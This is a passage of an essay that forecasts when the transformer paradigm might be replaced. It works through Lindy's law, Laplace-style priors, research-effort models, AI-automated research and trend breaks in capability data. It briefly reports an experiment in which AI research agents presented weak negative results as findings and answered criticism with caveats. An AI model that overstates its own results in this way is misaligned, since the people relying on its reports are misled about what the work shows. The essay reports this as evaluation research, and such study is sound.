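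His rule is known as Lindy's law: the longer something has lasted, the longer it will probably go on lasting. In *The Lindy Effect*, Ord (2023) traces the name to the mathematician Benoît Mandelbrot, who took it in 1982 from an anecdote about comedians' careers and a New York delicatessen.

### Where the nine years come from

The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott derived a version of the rule in *Implications of the Copernican principle for our future prospects* (1993). Copernicus showed that the Earth has no special place in the solar system, and Gott assumed that an observer has no special place in time either. Someone looking at a paradigm therefore sees it at a random moment in its life. The fraction of its life that has passed is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1, so the chance that this fraction is at most x is x.

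Suppose the paradigm is a years old. If it lasts at least t more years, its whole life is at least a + t years, and the fraction already gone is at most a/(a + t). The chance of that is also a/(a + t), which gives the rule:

P(the paradigm lasts at least t more years) = a / (a + t)

This equals one half when t = a, so the median wait equals the present age. It equals three quarters when t = a/3, which gives Alexander's 25% marks of 3 years for the transformer and 5.3 years for deep learning.

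The rule gives very wide ranges. Gott usually quoted a 95% interval, from 1/39 of the present age to 39 times it. For the transformer, that is about three months to 351 years more. The chance that it lasts another 81 years is 9/90, or 10%. Very long waits are likely enough to make the average wait infinite, so Alexander's nine years can only be a median.

Some versions of Lindy's law use the average instead of the median. Mandelbrot wrote that a career will on average continue for as long as it has already lasted, and Ord shows that this requires a distribution with a thinner tail, in which the chance of lasting t more years is (a/(a + t))². The average version forecasts a much earlier replacement for the transformer. The chance that something replaces it within three years is 1 − 0.75², or about 44%, and the median wait is under four years. Alexander's numbers match the median version, which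 is also the one Gott's argument supports.

### Is 2026 a random moment?

Gott tested his rule on the 313 heads of state and government in power on 27 May 1993, the day his article appeared. *Longevity of the Human Spaceflight Program* (Gott, 2007) reports that his 95% intervals proved right for 295 leaders and wrong for 17, with one case still open.

Caves (2008), in *Predicting future duration from present age*, argues that successes like this don't justify a forecast about one thing whose age is known. Suppose every AI paradigm lasted exactly 12 years. Half of all random observers would still arrive in the first half of a paradigm's life, as Gott says. But an observer who knew that the paradigm was nine years old would know it had three years left and wouldn't need Gott's rule. Once the age is known, the forecast depends on how long such things usually last. Caves finds that Gott's rule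 then holds only for one starting belief, that the chance of something lasting longer than a given time is inversely proportional to that time. This belief includes no typical lifespan, and he recommends the rule only to people who can't identify one.

To make the point, Caves collected the ages of 24 dogs owned by members of his university department. For each of the six dogs over ten years old, he offered to bet Gott $1,000, at two-to-one odds in Gott's favour, that the dog would not live to twice its age. Gott declined, and by 2008 all six had died. Gott objected that the oldest dogs in a group are special by definition, and that his 95% intervals would work for all 24 together. He is probably right, but an AI forecaster is like somebody who has one dog and knows its date of birth, so Caves's argument is stronger here.

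Ord explains why both men could be right. If someone estimates a person's remaining years of life annually, from birth to death, and always guesses that they equal the person's current age, the guesses will be too low in the first half of the person's life and too high in the second. The method therefore errs equally often in each direction, whatever the true pattern of lifespans. It is still a terrible method for humans because the errors are so large.

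The same thing would happen with the transformer. If something replaces it in 2035, when it is 18, the rule's median forecasts will have been too early if made before 2026 and too late if made after. One reader of Astral Codex Ten complained that in 2018 the rule would have predicted a new paradigm within a year. It would also have given a 75% chance of one by 2021, yet Alexander's list includes nothing as big as the transformer since 2017. The rule leads one to expect such failures early in a long life, but they give little reason to trust it.

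Alexander defends Lindy's law as a default for cases of "true ignorance". In Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, also from May 2026, he imagines walking past a geyser with a sign that gives the time of its last eruption. Another eruption within the hour seems likely if the last one was ten minutes ago, but not if it was 100,000 years ago. He adds that the best forecast comes from understanding the process.

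AI forecasters do know something about how long paradigms last. In Dhar's history, the three earlier paradigms led the field for roughly twenty, twenty and ten years. Three cases are not many, but they suggest that a paradigm typically lasts one or two decades, which makes the interval's upper end of 351 years implausible.

Gott accepts that information of this kind improves a forecast. When his article appeared, Bill Clinton had been US president for 127 days, and the rule predicted that he would serve another 3 to 4,953 days. Taking into account the terms of earlier presidents narrowed the range to 72 to 4,295 days. Adding the constitutional limit of two terms and the usual risks of death, defeat and resignation narrowed it further, to 226 to 2,796 days. Clinton left office 2,795 days after the article appeared.

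The random-moment assumption also depends on why people ask. Gott would not use his rule at a wedding to predict how long the marriage will last, because guests come specifically to see it begin. Few people asked what would replace the transformer before ChatGPT made it famous in late 2022. If nobody could have asked before then, the relevant age is only about four years, and the chance of a replacement within three years rises from 25% to an illustrative 43% (3/7). Or perhaps people mostly ask about replacements once an approach has begun to disappoint, and so tend to ask late in its life. I know of no way to tell from the dates alone which of these is true.

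### Counting more than one shift

Ord offers a better reason than Gott's for using the rule. Suppose that in any year without a shift so far, the chance of one arriving is the same (a constant hazard rate), but nobody knows what that chance is. Each year without a shift is evidence that the rate is low, so the expected wait grows. If every rate between zero and some maximum was equally likely at the start, the forecast soon approaches a/(a + t). On this reading, the transformer's nine years of dominance have made forecasters less confident that replacements come often, but have not made it any harder to replace. Ord adds that the effect depends on allowing rates very close to zero. Someone who is sure that shifts come at least once every fifty years, on average, should not expect the wait to keep growing forever.

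Treating the rate as unknown also lets a forecaster use several past shifts instead of one. Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace’s rule*, model events as a Poisson process, in which events arrive independently at a constant average rate r, so the chance of no events in t years is e^(−rt). They start with a prior proportional to 1/r, which gives equal weight to every tenfold range of rates. For example, a rate between one event a year and one a decade starts out as likely as a rate between one a decade and one a century. This is the only prior that gives the same answer whether one measures time in days or in decades.

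If k shifts have happened in T years, the likelihood of that record is proportional to r^k × e^(−rT). Multiplying by the prior gives r^(k−1) × e^(−rT), which shows how plausible each rate now is. The chance of no shift in the next t years is the average of e^(−rt) over those rates, which works out at (T/(T + t))^k. So:

P(at least one shift in the next t years) = 1 − (T / (T + t))^k

With k = 1, this is Lindy's law again. The table applies the formula to different ways of counting, as of 2026. All percentages are illustrative.

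| Shifts counted | k | T (years) | Chance within 3 years | Chance within 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The transformer | 1 | 9 | 25% | 53% |
| Deep learning | 1 | 16 | 16% | 38% |
| Deep learning and the transformer | 2 | 16 | 29% | 62% |
| Alexander's landmarks of 2010, 2017, 2022 and 2024 | 4 | 16 | 50% | 86% |
| The same four and the multi-layer perceptron of 1967 | 5 | 59 | 22% | 54% |
| Dhar's three shifts, from about 1988 | 3 | 38 | 20% | 50% |

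Each count includes the shift that opens the window. Sevilla and Erdil point out that a window chosen to start at a shift is certain to contain it, so that shift carries no information about the rate. By that argument it should not count, but then a window with only one shift would have k = 0, and the formula would give no chance of another. To prevent this, they recommend adding one imaginary event, which restores the original count. However, in a worked example about earthquakes in Chile, they drop the opening earthquake and add nothing. Using that method would change the 50% in the table to 40%.

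They also note that adding the imaginary event has the same effect as assuming that the observer arrives at a random moment. So anyone who rejects Gott's assumption has some reason to prefer the 40% figure, but needs a different prior to say anything about a single shift.

The older method, which forecasters still use most readily, is Laplace's rule of succession. Laplace imagined drawing balls from an urn with an unknown share of black ones, and assumed that every share was equally likely before the first draw. After S black balls in N draws, the chance that the next is black is (S + 1)/(N + 2). If each of the nine years since 2017 counts as a draw, and none has brought another shift as large as the transformer, the chance of one is 1/11, or 9%, for the next year and 23% for the next three years.

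Treating each year as one draw is arbitrary. The same record gives 20% with three-year periods and 25% with months. A forecast should not depend on this choice, so Sevilla and Erdil wrote their formula to remove the dependence. Laplace's rule gives results closer to theirs when the periods are shorter or there are more events. For the four landmarks since 2010, Laplace's rule with yearly draws gives 51%, against 50% in the table.

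*Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession* raises a different objection, that the rule usually overstates the chance of an unprecedented event because it gives that event a 50% chance in the first period. This is a serious fault in a forecast of AGI, which has never happened, but it matters less for paradigm shifts, which have happened before.

### If AGI needs two shifts

Alexander's argument assumes that one paradigm shift would be enough to reach AGI. A sceptic could reply that AGI needs two. The first might be a way for models to keep learning after release, and the second might be something nobody can identify until the first is in place.

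With one shift in nine years, the formula gives a 75% chance of no shift in the next three years, about a 19% chance of exactly one, and about a 6% chance of two or more. The chance of two or more is (t/(T + t))², which is 0.25 × 0.25 when T is nine years and t is three. The chance of at least one shift reaches 25% after three years and 50% after nine, but the chance of at least two takes more than twice as long to reach the same levels, at nine years and about twenty-two.

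The 6% would be lower if forecasters knew the rate. A known rate that gives a 25% chance of at least one shift in three years gives only a 3.4% chance of at least two. Not knowing the rate makes a second shift more likely, because an early first shift would be evidence that shifts come often.

If smaller landmarks also count as shifts, there have been four since 2010, and the chance of two or more in three years is much higher, at about 18%. But this figure includes advances on the scale of the first chatbots, so it doesn't measure the chance of what a sceptic may think AGI needs, which is two advances on the scale of the transformer.

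Even after a shift, a useful product might take years to arrive. Alexander notes that five years passed between the transformer and ChatGPT. He thinks the next delay would be shorter, because most of those five years went into building larger systems and the laboratories now have the computing power. If the delay were five years again, the point at which he sees a 25% chance of a useful product would be eight years away instead of three.

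### Which past events belong on the list?

A base rate depends on the reference class, the set of past cases that a forecaster counts. Any future event belongs to many such sets, and the formula doesn't determine which one to use, a difficulty known as the reference class problem. In the comments on Alexander's post, one reader wrote that modern humans have existed for 300,000 years without AGI, so by Lindy's law it should arrive in about the year 302026. Another asked whether a social upheaval as large as AGI should be 170 years away, counting from the Industrial Revolution, or 10,000 years away, counting from the invention of farming.

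These examples are jokes, or close to it, but they apply the rule exactly as Alexander does. His reference class is better because the conditions that produced the transformer (well-funded laboratories, fast chips, a large research community) still exist, while almost nothing about the Stone Age bears on the next three years of AI research. A good reference class has to resemble the present, but the closer the resemblance, the fewer cases the class contains. A third reader objected that Alexander's contains only one.

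Deep learning could also be dated from 2015, when a much deeper image-recognition network called ResNet appeared, instead of 2010. This would only raise the three-year chance from 16% to 21%. How large an advance must be to qualify matters more. Counting all four landmarks instead of deep learning alone triples the probability.

Hindsight makes the decades before 2010 look quieter than they were, because Alexander's list leaves out approaches that did not lead to LLMs. Hindsight is also least reliable for the most recent years. In 2016, four years after AlexNet won its contest, one commenter left a doctoral programme in AI, convinced that deep learning was a fad. If somebody has already published the next shift and hardly anyone has noticed, the count since 2010 should be five, and the chance of another within three years is 58%. But reasoning models may look like a minor step by 2040, and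 without them the count is three and the chance is 40%.

The formula's assumption of a constant rate also looks doubtful. On Alexander's list, 43 years separate the multi-layer perceptron from deep learning, and three more landmarks follow within 14 years. If four events fell at random between 1967 and 2026, the chance that all four would come in the last 16 years is (16/59)⁴, or about 0.5%. Because the landmarks cluster this way, including the one from 1967 lowers the three-year chance in the table from 50% to 22%. Some of the long gap comes from landmarks the list omits, and the shifts in Dhar's history, which fills the gap, look much more evenly spaced.

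The gaps between landmarks since 2010 were seven, five and two years, which is weak evidence of acceleration. A few readers thought the pattern did point to acceleration, which would mean the next landmark may already be due. But three gaps would come in descending order one time in six even if the rate were constant. Recent events also look larger than they will later, so lists of landmarks tend to have more entries near the end.

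Another explanation is that one shift makes others possible. Tuning on human feedback and reasoning models both built on the transformer, so the landmarks of 2017, 2022 and 2024 are hardly independent evidence. If they form one cluster, there have been two clusters since 2010, and the chance of a new one within three years is 29%. For large shifts, I would trust that figure more than the 50%. It is also close to Alexander's 25%, although his argument was weaker. But it assumes the rate of the past 16 years will continue for the next three, so it is too low if the rate is rising.

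## Do more researchers, more compute and AI researchers raise the rate?

A forecast based only on the dates of past shifts treats 2018 and 2026 alike, although far more people now work on AI and they have far more computing power (compute). If discoveries depend on how much research people do, a forecaster should instead measure how much research effort passed between shifts, and estimate how much the next few years will bring.

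### Trials instead of years

Davidson (2021) worked out a method for this in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a report for Open Philanthropy, which funds work on risks from AI. He imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research began, and learned each year only how much labour and compute the field had used and that AGI had not arrived. By AGI he meant programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. He asked what chance this person should give in 2021 to AGI arriving by the end of 2036.

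He started from Laplace's rule of succession. With one trial a year, 64 years of failure give a 1/66 chance of success in the next year and a 20% chance by 2036. Davidson considers this far too high because of the rule's 50% chance for the first trial, so he chose the first-trial probability himself, by comparing AGI with other technologies, such as ambitious goals that a serious scientific field was explicitly trying to reach. If that probability is 1/X, and everything else stays as in Laplace's rule, then after n failures:

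P(success on the next trial) = 1 / (X + n)

Laplace's rule is the case X = 2. Davidson's central choice was X = 300, with a plausible range from 100 to 1,000. With X = 300, the chance for the next year is 1/364, and the chance by 2036 is about 4%. The 64 failures barely change the estimate, since they only raise the denominator from 300 to 364. Davidson concluded that the failure to build AGI so far was not strong evidence against AGI arriving soon.

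A trial doesn't have to be a year. Davidson also counted percentage increases in the total number of researcher-years ever spent on AI, and in the compute used to develop the largest systems. His chances of AGI by 2036 were:

| What counts as a trial | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% |
| An increase in researcher-years | 2% | 8% | 15% |
| An increase in compute | 2% | 15% | 22% |

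The estimates rise down the table because he expected both inputs to grow quickly, which puts a disproportionate number of trials in the years before 2036. He reached his overall estimate of 8% by giving each kind of trial a starting weight of 30% and leaving 10% for the possibility that nobody can ever build AGI. He said he set these weights by intuition. Other assumptions he found plausible gave estimates from 1% to 18%.

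The 8% is now mainly of historical interest. Davidson offered it as a starting point for people to revise with other evidence, and it doesn't account for what AI systems can do or for anything that has happened since 2020. The idea of counting trials remains more useful, and it is easier to apply to paradigm shifts than to AGI because shifts have happened before, so nobody has to guess a first-trial probability.

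### A field that keeps growing

Suppose research effort grows at a continuous rate of 25% a year from 2017, when the transformer appeared. By 2026 it is 9.5 times as large. If the field starts at one unit of work a year, its total after t years is (e^(0.25t) − 1)/0.25. That comes to 33.95 units for the past nine years and 42.39 for the next three, so the field would do more research in the next three years than in the previous nine. Applying Lindy's rule to effort instead of calendar years raises the probability of a transformer-sized shift within three years from 25% to 42.39/(33.95 + 42.39), or about 56%. The median wait falls from nine years to about two and a half.

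Most of this increase comes from past growth in effort. The chance would still be 46% if effort stayed at its 2026 level, and 30% if it immediately fell by half.

For a shift as large as deep learning, counting from 2010, the same calculation gives 53%, compared with 16% based on calendar years. When effort has grown exponentially for long enough, the chance of a shift within t years approaches 1 − e^(−0.25t), whatever the date of the last one. The forecast then depends almost entirely on the growth rate and hardly at all on how rare such shifts have been, which should make forecasters suspicious of it.

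The record since 2020 also counts somewhat against measuring by effort. In 2020, this method would have given a 68% chance of another transformer-sized shift by 2023, and in 2023 it would have given a 59% chance of one by 2026. If Scott Alexander's list is right, there was no such shift in either period. The chance of six years without one was 13% by the effort method and 33% by the calendar. A forecaster who trusted the two methods equally in 2020 should now give 72% of the weight to the calendar, which makes the combined forecast for the next three years about 34%. This evidence is fairly weak, since it comes from one quiet period and depends on the judgement that reasoning models were too small a change to count.

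Total effort may also be the wrong thing to measure, because someone who spends the year making a transformer run faster is not deliberately looking for its replacement. If the share of effort devoted to alternatives fell from 40% in 2017 to 5% in 2026 (illustrative figures), work on alternatives would have grown by less than a fifth, even though the field as a whole grew 9.5-fold. The effort forecast would then be close to the calendar forecast.

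### When ideas get harder to find

Extra research can also yield less because researchers have already found the easy ideas. Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb made the standard case for this in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). They found that doubling the density of computer chips every two years had come to take more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s, which means each researcher's contribution to that pace fell by roughly 7% a year.

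The table lets the yield of each unit of research fall in the illustrative case, while effort keeps growing at 25% a year.

| Yearly fall in yield | Chance of a transformer-sized shift within 3 years | Median wait |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56% | 2.6 years |
| 10% | 43% | 3.7 years |
| 20% | 31% | 6.2 years |
| 25% | 25% | 9 years |
| 30% | 20% | 17 years |

At 25%, the fall in yield cancels the growth in effort, so the forecast is the same as one based on years alone. In the last row, the field accomplishes less each year despite its growth, and the shift has about a 36% chance of never happening.

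If the yield of research effort fell by 7% a year, as in the chip industry, the three-year chance of a paradigm shift would be 47%. But 7% may be the wrong rate for AI, because research effort on chips also grew by about 7% a year, and the two rates should match if each discovery makes the next one harder. In that case, a field whose effort grew by 25% a year would exhaust its easy ideas sooner, and its yield would also fall by about 25% a year. That would cancel the gain from the added effort, whereas a 7% fall would leave most of it.

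AI's own record better fits the case where the rates match, at least for small improvements. The computing power needed for a given result fell roughly threefold a year for a decade while the research community grew. If the community grew at the illustrative 25% a year, the same threefold gain took more than nine times as much effort at the end of the decade as at the start. Large ideas may not follow this pattern. A paradigm shift can make many new improvements easy to find, as deep learning did, and there have been too few shifts to measure how quickly they become harder to find.

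Davidson's method counts each 1% increase in total effort as one trial. This already allows for ideas getting harder to find, because each increase takes more work than the one before. In the illustrative case for the transformer, total effort grows about 30-fold from the end of the first year to 2026, which is 341 increases of 1%. The next three years add only 81, so the chance of a shift in that period is 81/(341 + 81), or 19%. Counting the same eight past years by the calendar gives 27%. Counting by effort therefore lowers this forecast, although it doubled Davidson's forecast for AGI. The effect differs because Davidson compared a boom with the six decades before it, while a count that starts in 2017 compares the boom with its own beginning, when the total was small and each 1% increase took less work.

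### The price of a lifetime's computation

One reason to expect new paradigms, given by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, depends less on the number of researchers. In 2025, he estimated that a training run of 3 × 10^23 operations, perhaps about as much computation as a human brain performs in a lifetime, cost roughly $200,000. He expected the price to fall to about $30,000 within five years. Researchers may now be able to afford many experiments on that scale, as well as some much larger runs, and this could be around the point at which AGI becomes possible.

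His prices imply that a dollar buys nearly 1.5 times as much computation each year, which matches the hardware trend that Genewein and colleagues use. A budget of $1 billion would have bought 5,000 such runs in 2025 and would buy about 33,000 in 2030. This weakens one reason laboratories neglect alternatives. Few would pay $2 billion to test an idea with a 5% chance of success, but many could pay $200,000, including universities. However, the cheap test only helps if it predicts results at full scale, and an approach that looks mediocre in a small run may still be the one that would do best in a large one.

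People learn to think with a lifetime's computation, so that amount is an attractive benchmark for AI. But OpenAI used about as much to train GPT-3, which was far below human level. Arguments based on this benchmark therefore depend on someone finding a method that learns far more from the same computation.

One critic questioned using a single lifetime's computation as the yardstick. A baby is born with a brain shaped by hundreds of millions of years of evolution, and researchers searching for a new learning method may have to repeat part of that search. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on biological anchors, the source of this comparison, put evolution's computation at around 10^41 operations. Even the midpoint between the two amounts on a logarithmic scale is nearly 600 million times a lifetime's computation.

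Greenblatt replied that evolution seems extremely inefficient, so he gives less weight to the amount of computation it used. The critic answered that evolution also had far more data than any lifetime provides, so some of that computation would have produced useful information. They agreed that both yardsticks deserve some weight. Greenblatt did not think cheap computation alone justified more than about a 25% chance of AGI within ten years. The argument is probably a better reason to expect more attempts at a paradigm shift than to expect any particular number of them to succeed.

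### AI systems that do research

AI may soon let laboratories add researchers much faster than universities can train them. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, introduced an index of how much of the company's AI research and development its Claude models perform. The scale runs from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, with no human involvement. At AL4, Claude completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports that AL4's share of the work rose from less than 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August, and that none of the work had reached AL5.

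The index is a prototype. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Anthropic compiled it from Slack messages and other internal records. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that the company also acknowledged the risk in having AI systems assess AI-generated work. Even a perfect index would measure only who does the work, so it could rise to 90% without research going any faster if the remaining 10% limited the speed.

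By September, Anthropic had found no sustained doubling of its pace. In its safety documentation for Claude Opus 5.5, it estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* by the blogger thezvi. In November, after examining Anthropic's internal data for 11 weeks, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimated that benchmark scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR was confident that the acceleration did not come from faster growth in training compute.

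METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI. But Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out that METR's estimate of the acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and drops to 1.4 when models from other laboratories are included. Outsiders also cannot easily check METR's reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR's evaluators had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). More broadly, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says in *When AI Builds AI* that nearly all information about automated AI research comes from what companies choose to release.

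The two accounts of Anthropic's pace can be reconciled, because a speed-up of "at least 1.5" allows for 1.9, and METR's data run later and include unreleased models. However, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR thinks that Anthropic's public risk report of August understated the acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) adds that the mid-July models may plausibly have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. An acceleration of between 1.4 and 2 times seems the fairest reading.

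Anthropic staff who used its best internal model gave a much larger number in informal polls and interviews, saying on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. Such answers deserve caution, and METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey in May, partly because people find it hard to give calibrated answers to such questions. But the 12 and the 1.9 could both be right. If half of all research work went 12 times as fast and the other half went no faster, the whole would go only about 1.85 times as fast. METR's Thomas Kwa thinks a large rise in code output need not mean an equal rise in research, though others at METR disagree. Readers of an essay by Kwa discussed the same limit. If the work other than coding takes half the time and nothing can replace it, even instant coding can at most double the output.

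### What the agents did with an open question

METR's estimate concerns well-specified tasks, and the search for a new paradigm is not well specified. OpenAI's claims are limited in a similar way. In September 2026 it announced that it had built an "automated research intern", by which it means a system that completes well-defined research tasks of a few days under human direction. Its next goal, for March 2028, is an AI researcher that can make progress on deep learning itself.

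AI systems have also quickly become better at reproducing published results, another well-defined task. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that in 2024 they succeeded about 20% of the time on CORE-Bench, which requires rerunning a paper's code and confirming its findings. Fifteen months later, they had more or less solved the benchmark.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested something closer to original research. They took two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and gave the central question of each to an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8. The agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing credits. It also had full access to the web, but could not look up the answers because the papers had not been published. The researchers who wrote the papers then graded the agent's work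 as they would a conference submission.

The agents did all the engineering without human help and proposed directions much like those the authors had taken. Both papers still earned clear rejections, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents tested their hypotheses on small datasets they had put together by hand or generated, and presented the weak negative results as findings. They abandoned their most ambitious aims within the first ten hours and never fundamentally changed course afterward. AI reviewers pointed out many of the same faults that the human authors later found, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. They finished after using less than half of the model budget. A run with a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, on one of the questions had nearly all the same problems.

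Two papers are a small sample, and the graders, who had already answered the question in their own way, knew that a machine had written the work. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat the experiment with newer models, which may well do better. Still, the failures are informative because they concern the judgement that a paradigm shift demands. An agent that can't tell when an approach is failing will be slow to replace it. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish likewise wrote that METR's report found AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026).

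### Does automation favour small steps?

Jeannot (2026), in *The Industrialization of Research*, worries that automated science will produce many incremental results while paradigm shifts become rarer, because developers optimise these systems to work within existing frameworks. He suggests giving an AI all the scientific data available up to 1905 and seeing whether it discovers special relativity. In his view, Einstein had to abandon the concepts of his time, while language models recombine what they have learned.

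This is an argument rather than a finding, and relativity may be too demanding a comparison for AI research. Neither the transformer nor the deep networks of 2012 needed a leap of that kind. Jeannot himself describes how an OpenAI model disproved an 80-year-old geometry conjecture in 2026, using tools from number theory that nobody had thought to apply to it. Combining existing ideas in this way might be enough to find a successor to the transformer. AI systems could also try thousands of neglected designs that are too risky for a doctoral project, and many of those trials would be affordable at Greenblatt's prices.

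The more serious problem is how AI agents would choose among the results. Agents do best when a program can score their work automatically, and the easiest scores to get come from benchmarks and training recipes that researchers have refined around transformers for years. A new design often starts out worse than a mature one. An agent that keeps only the designs that currently score highest will discard it, unless someone tells the agent to give low-scoring designs more time or to measure how fast they improve.

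If AI help doubled the rate at which shifts arrive, the next three years would count as six, and the 25% estimate based on calendar time would rise to 6/(9 + 6), or 40%. If it doubled the pace of ordinary improvements but sped up the search for alternatives by only a fifth, the chance would rise to about 29%. The evidence from Kirgis and colleagues fits the smaller figure better for now. Even 29% could be too high, because a transformer that improves twice as fast is harder to overtake, and its developers have less reason to look for something else.

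## Can a shift be measured as a break in the trend of AI progress?

Any count of past shifts depends on someone's judgement about which advances were large enough to include. Under the capability definition, a forecaster might replace that judgement with measurement, by plotting the capability of AI systems over time and counting each lasting break in the trend as a shift. The reasoning models of 2024 are a good test case because several groups have measured the capability of systems released before and after them.

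### How to find a break

A trend can break by jumping or by changing pace. Suppose a score has been rising by b points a year. After a break at time τ, it follows

score = a + b·t + d + c·(t − τ)

where t is the date, a is the starting level, d is the size of the jump and c is the change in the yearly gain. A jump of four points in a trend of eight points a year brings everything forward by six months and then adds nothing more. If the yearly gain doubles instead, the lead keeps growing, and after three years it is worth three years of progress at the old pace.

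The research organisation Epoch AI looked for a change of pace in its Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 on this index and GPT-5 scores 150. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* covers 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025. Epoch kept only the 17 that set a new record and tested 5,000 possible dates for a break in their trend. For each date, it used least squares to fit two straight lines that meet there. The total error was smallest for 8 April 2024. The best score rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and by 15.5 points a year afterwards, an acceleration that Epoch rounds to 90%.

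Two lines can always fit 17 points at least as well as one, so the fit has to improve enough to justify the extra parameters. The Bayesian information criterion, a standard test for this, favored two lines with a Bayes factor of 5.7. Someone who began with even odds would be about 85% sure that two lines describe the record better than one.

The date of the break is much less certain. When Epoch repeated the fit on resampled data, the 90% intervals were March 2023 to August 2024 for the break and 1.3 to 3.1 times for the speed-up. Epoch also didn't compare the two lines with a smoothly accelerating curve. *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*, which describes the method behind the index, notes that real accelerations might be more continuous than a single breakpoint allows.

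### Did the trend break before reasoning models arrived?

OpenAI released o1-preview, the first model with built-in step-by-step reasoning, on 12 September 2024. That was five months after Epoch's estimated breakpoint and a few weeks after the end of its uncertainty interval. A sceptic could conclude that reasoning models came too late to have caused the acceleration.

However, Epoch's method requires the two trend lines to meet, so it cannot represent a jump. As an illustration, suppose the best score rose by 8.3 points a year until September, jumped by three points, and then rose by 15.5 points a year. Extended backwards, the later line would cross the earlier one in April, 3/(15.5 − 8.3), or about 0.42, years before the jump. The method could therefore show a September jump as a change in slope that began in spring.

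The scores are consistent with either a jump or a steady trend, depending on which models are compared. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 130.0 in June 2024, and o1-preview scored 135.2 84 days later. That is a gain of 5.2 points, when the later average pace of about 15 points a year would give 3.5. The best score before o1-preview was 132.3, which Gemini 1.5 Pro, not a reasoning model, had reached in May. The best score in September was 136.4, from o1-mini, a smaller model released alongside o1-preview. The gain between these two records was 4.1 points in 111 days, slightly less than the later average pace would give. The uncertainty in single scores is larger than any of these differences. Epoch's interval for o1-preview runs from 129.7 to 139.7.

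Epoch tested this again in *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), fitting eight curves to four measures of capability and comparing how well each predicted results from the following six months. Across three of the measures, two separate lines did best, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Sorting models by type instead of date avoids the problem of the early breakpoint. But several smoothly accelerating curves also did well on individual measures, so the data do not show that progress changed at a particular moment.

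On the fourth measure, a set of machine-learning problems called WeirdML, Epoch found no acceleration. Models get five attempts to submit working code and cannot use outside tools. Epoch suggests that laboratories have not trained models for these conditions. It also had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, which makes a break hard to detect. The three measures that did accelerate focus heavily on programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answers. Progress on work that is harder to check may not have sped up as much.

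### METR's doubling times

METR instead measures a model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task the model has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long a human expert needs. METR fits a straight line to the logarithm of this length, so a constant slope means a constant doubling time. The same numbers plotted on a linear scale would curve upwards and seem to accelerate even if the doubling time never changed.

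METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives doubling times before and after METR revised its set of tasks:

| Models released since | Old tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

A doubling time of 196 days multiplies the horizon by 3.6 a year, and one of 89 days multiplies it by 17. The first row also includes the fast years since 2024, so the difference in growth before and after the start of 2024 is probably larger than the difference between these two rates.

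The table also shows that changing the test can steepen a trend. METR's new tasks lowered its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised its estimate for GPT-5 by 55%. Because the trend line now started lower and ended higher, the doubling time since 2023 shrank by about a fifth, although the models were largely the same. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty.

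There are other reasons to be cautious about METR's measurements. Human experts have been timed on only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and the other times are estimates. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), the choice of tasks alone often makes time horizons uncertain by a factor of two in both directions. A statistical mistake, corrected in March 2026, had inflated the horizons of recent models more than those of older ones. Leaving out the public tasks cuts Claude Opus 4.6's horizon from about 12 hours to about 7. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that values above 16 hours are unreliable, which makes the measure nearly useless for spotting another break soon. One of the measure's designers wrote in METR (2026) that many readers overstate its precision.

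These problems probably do not explain all of the acceleration. A doubling time of 89 days gives about 8.2 doublings in two years. Even if the latest horizons were overestimated by a factor of two, there would have been about 7.2 doublings, or one about every 101 days.

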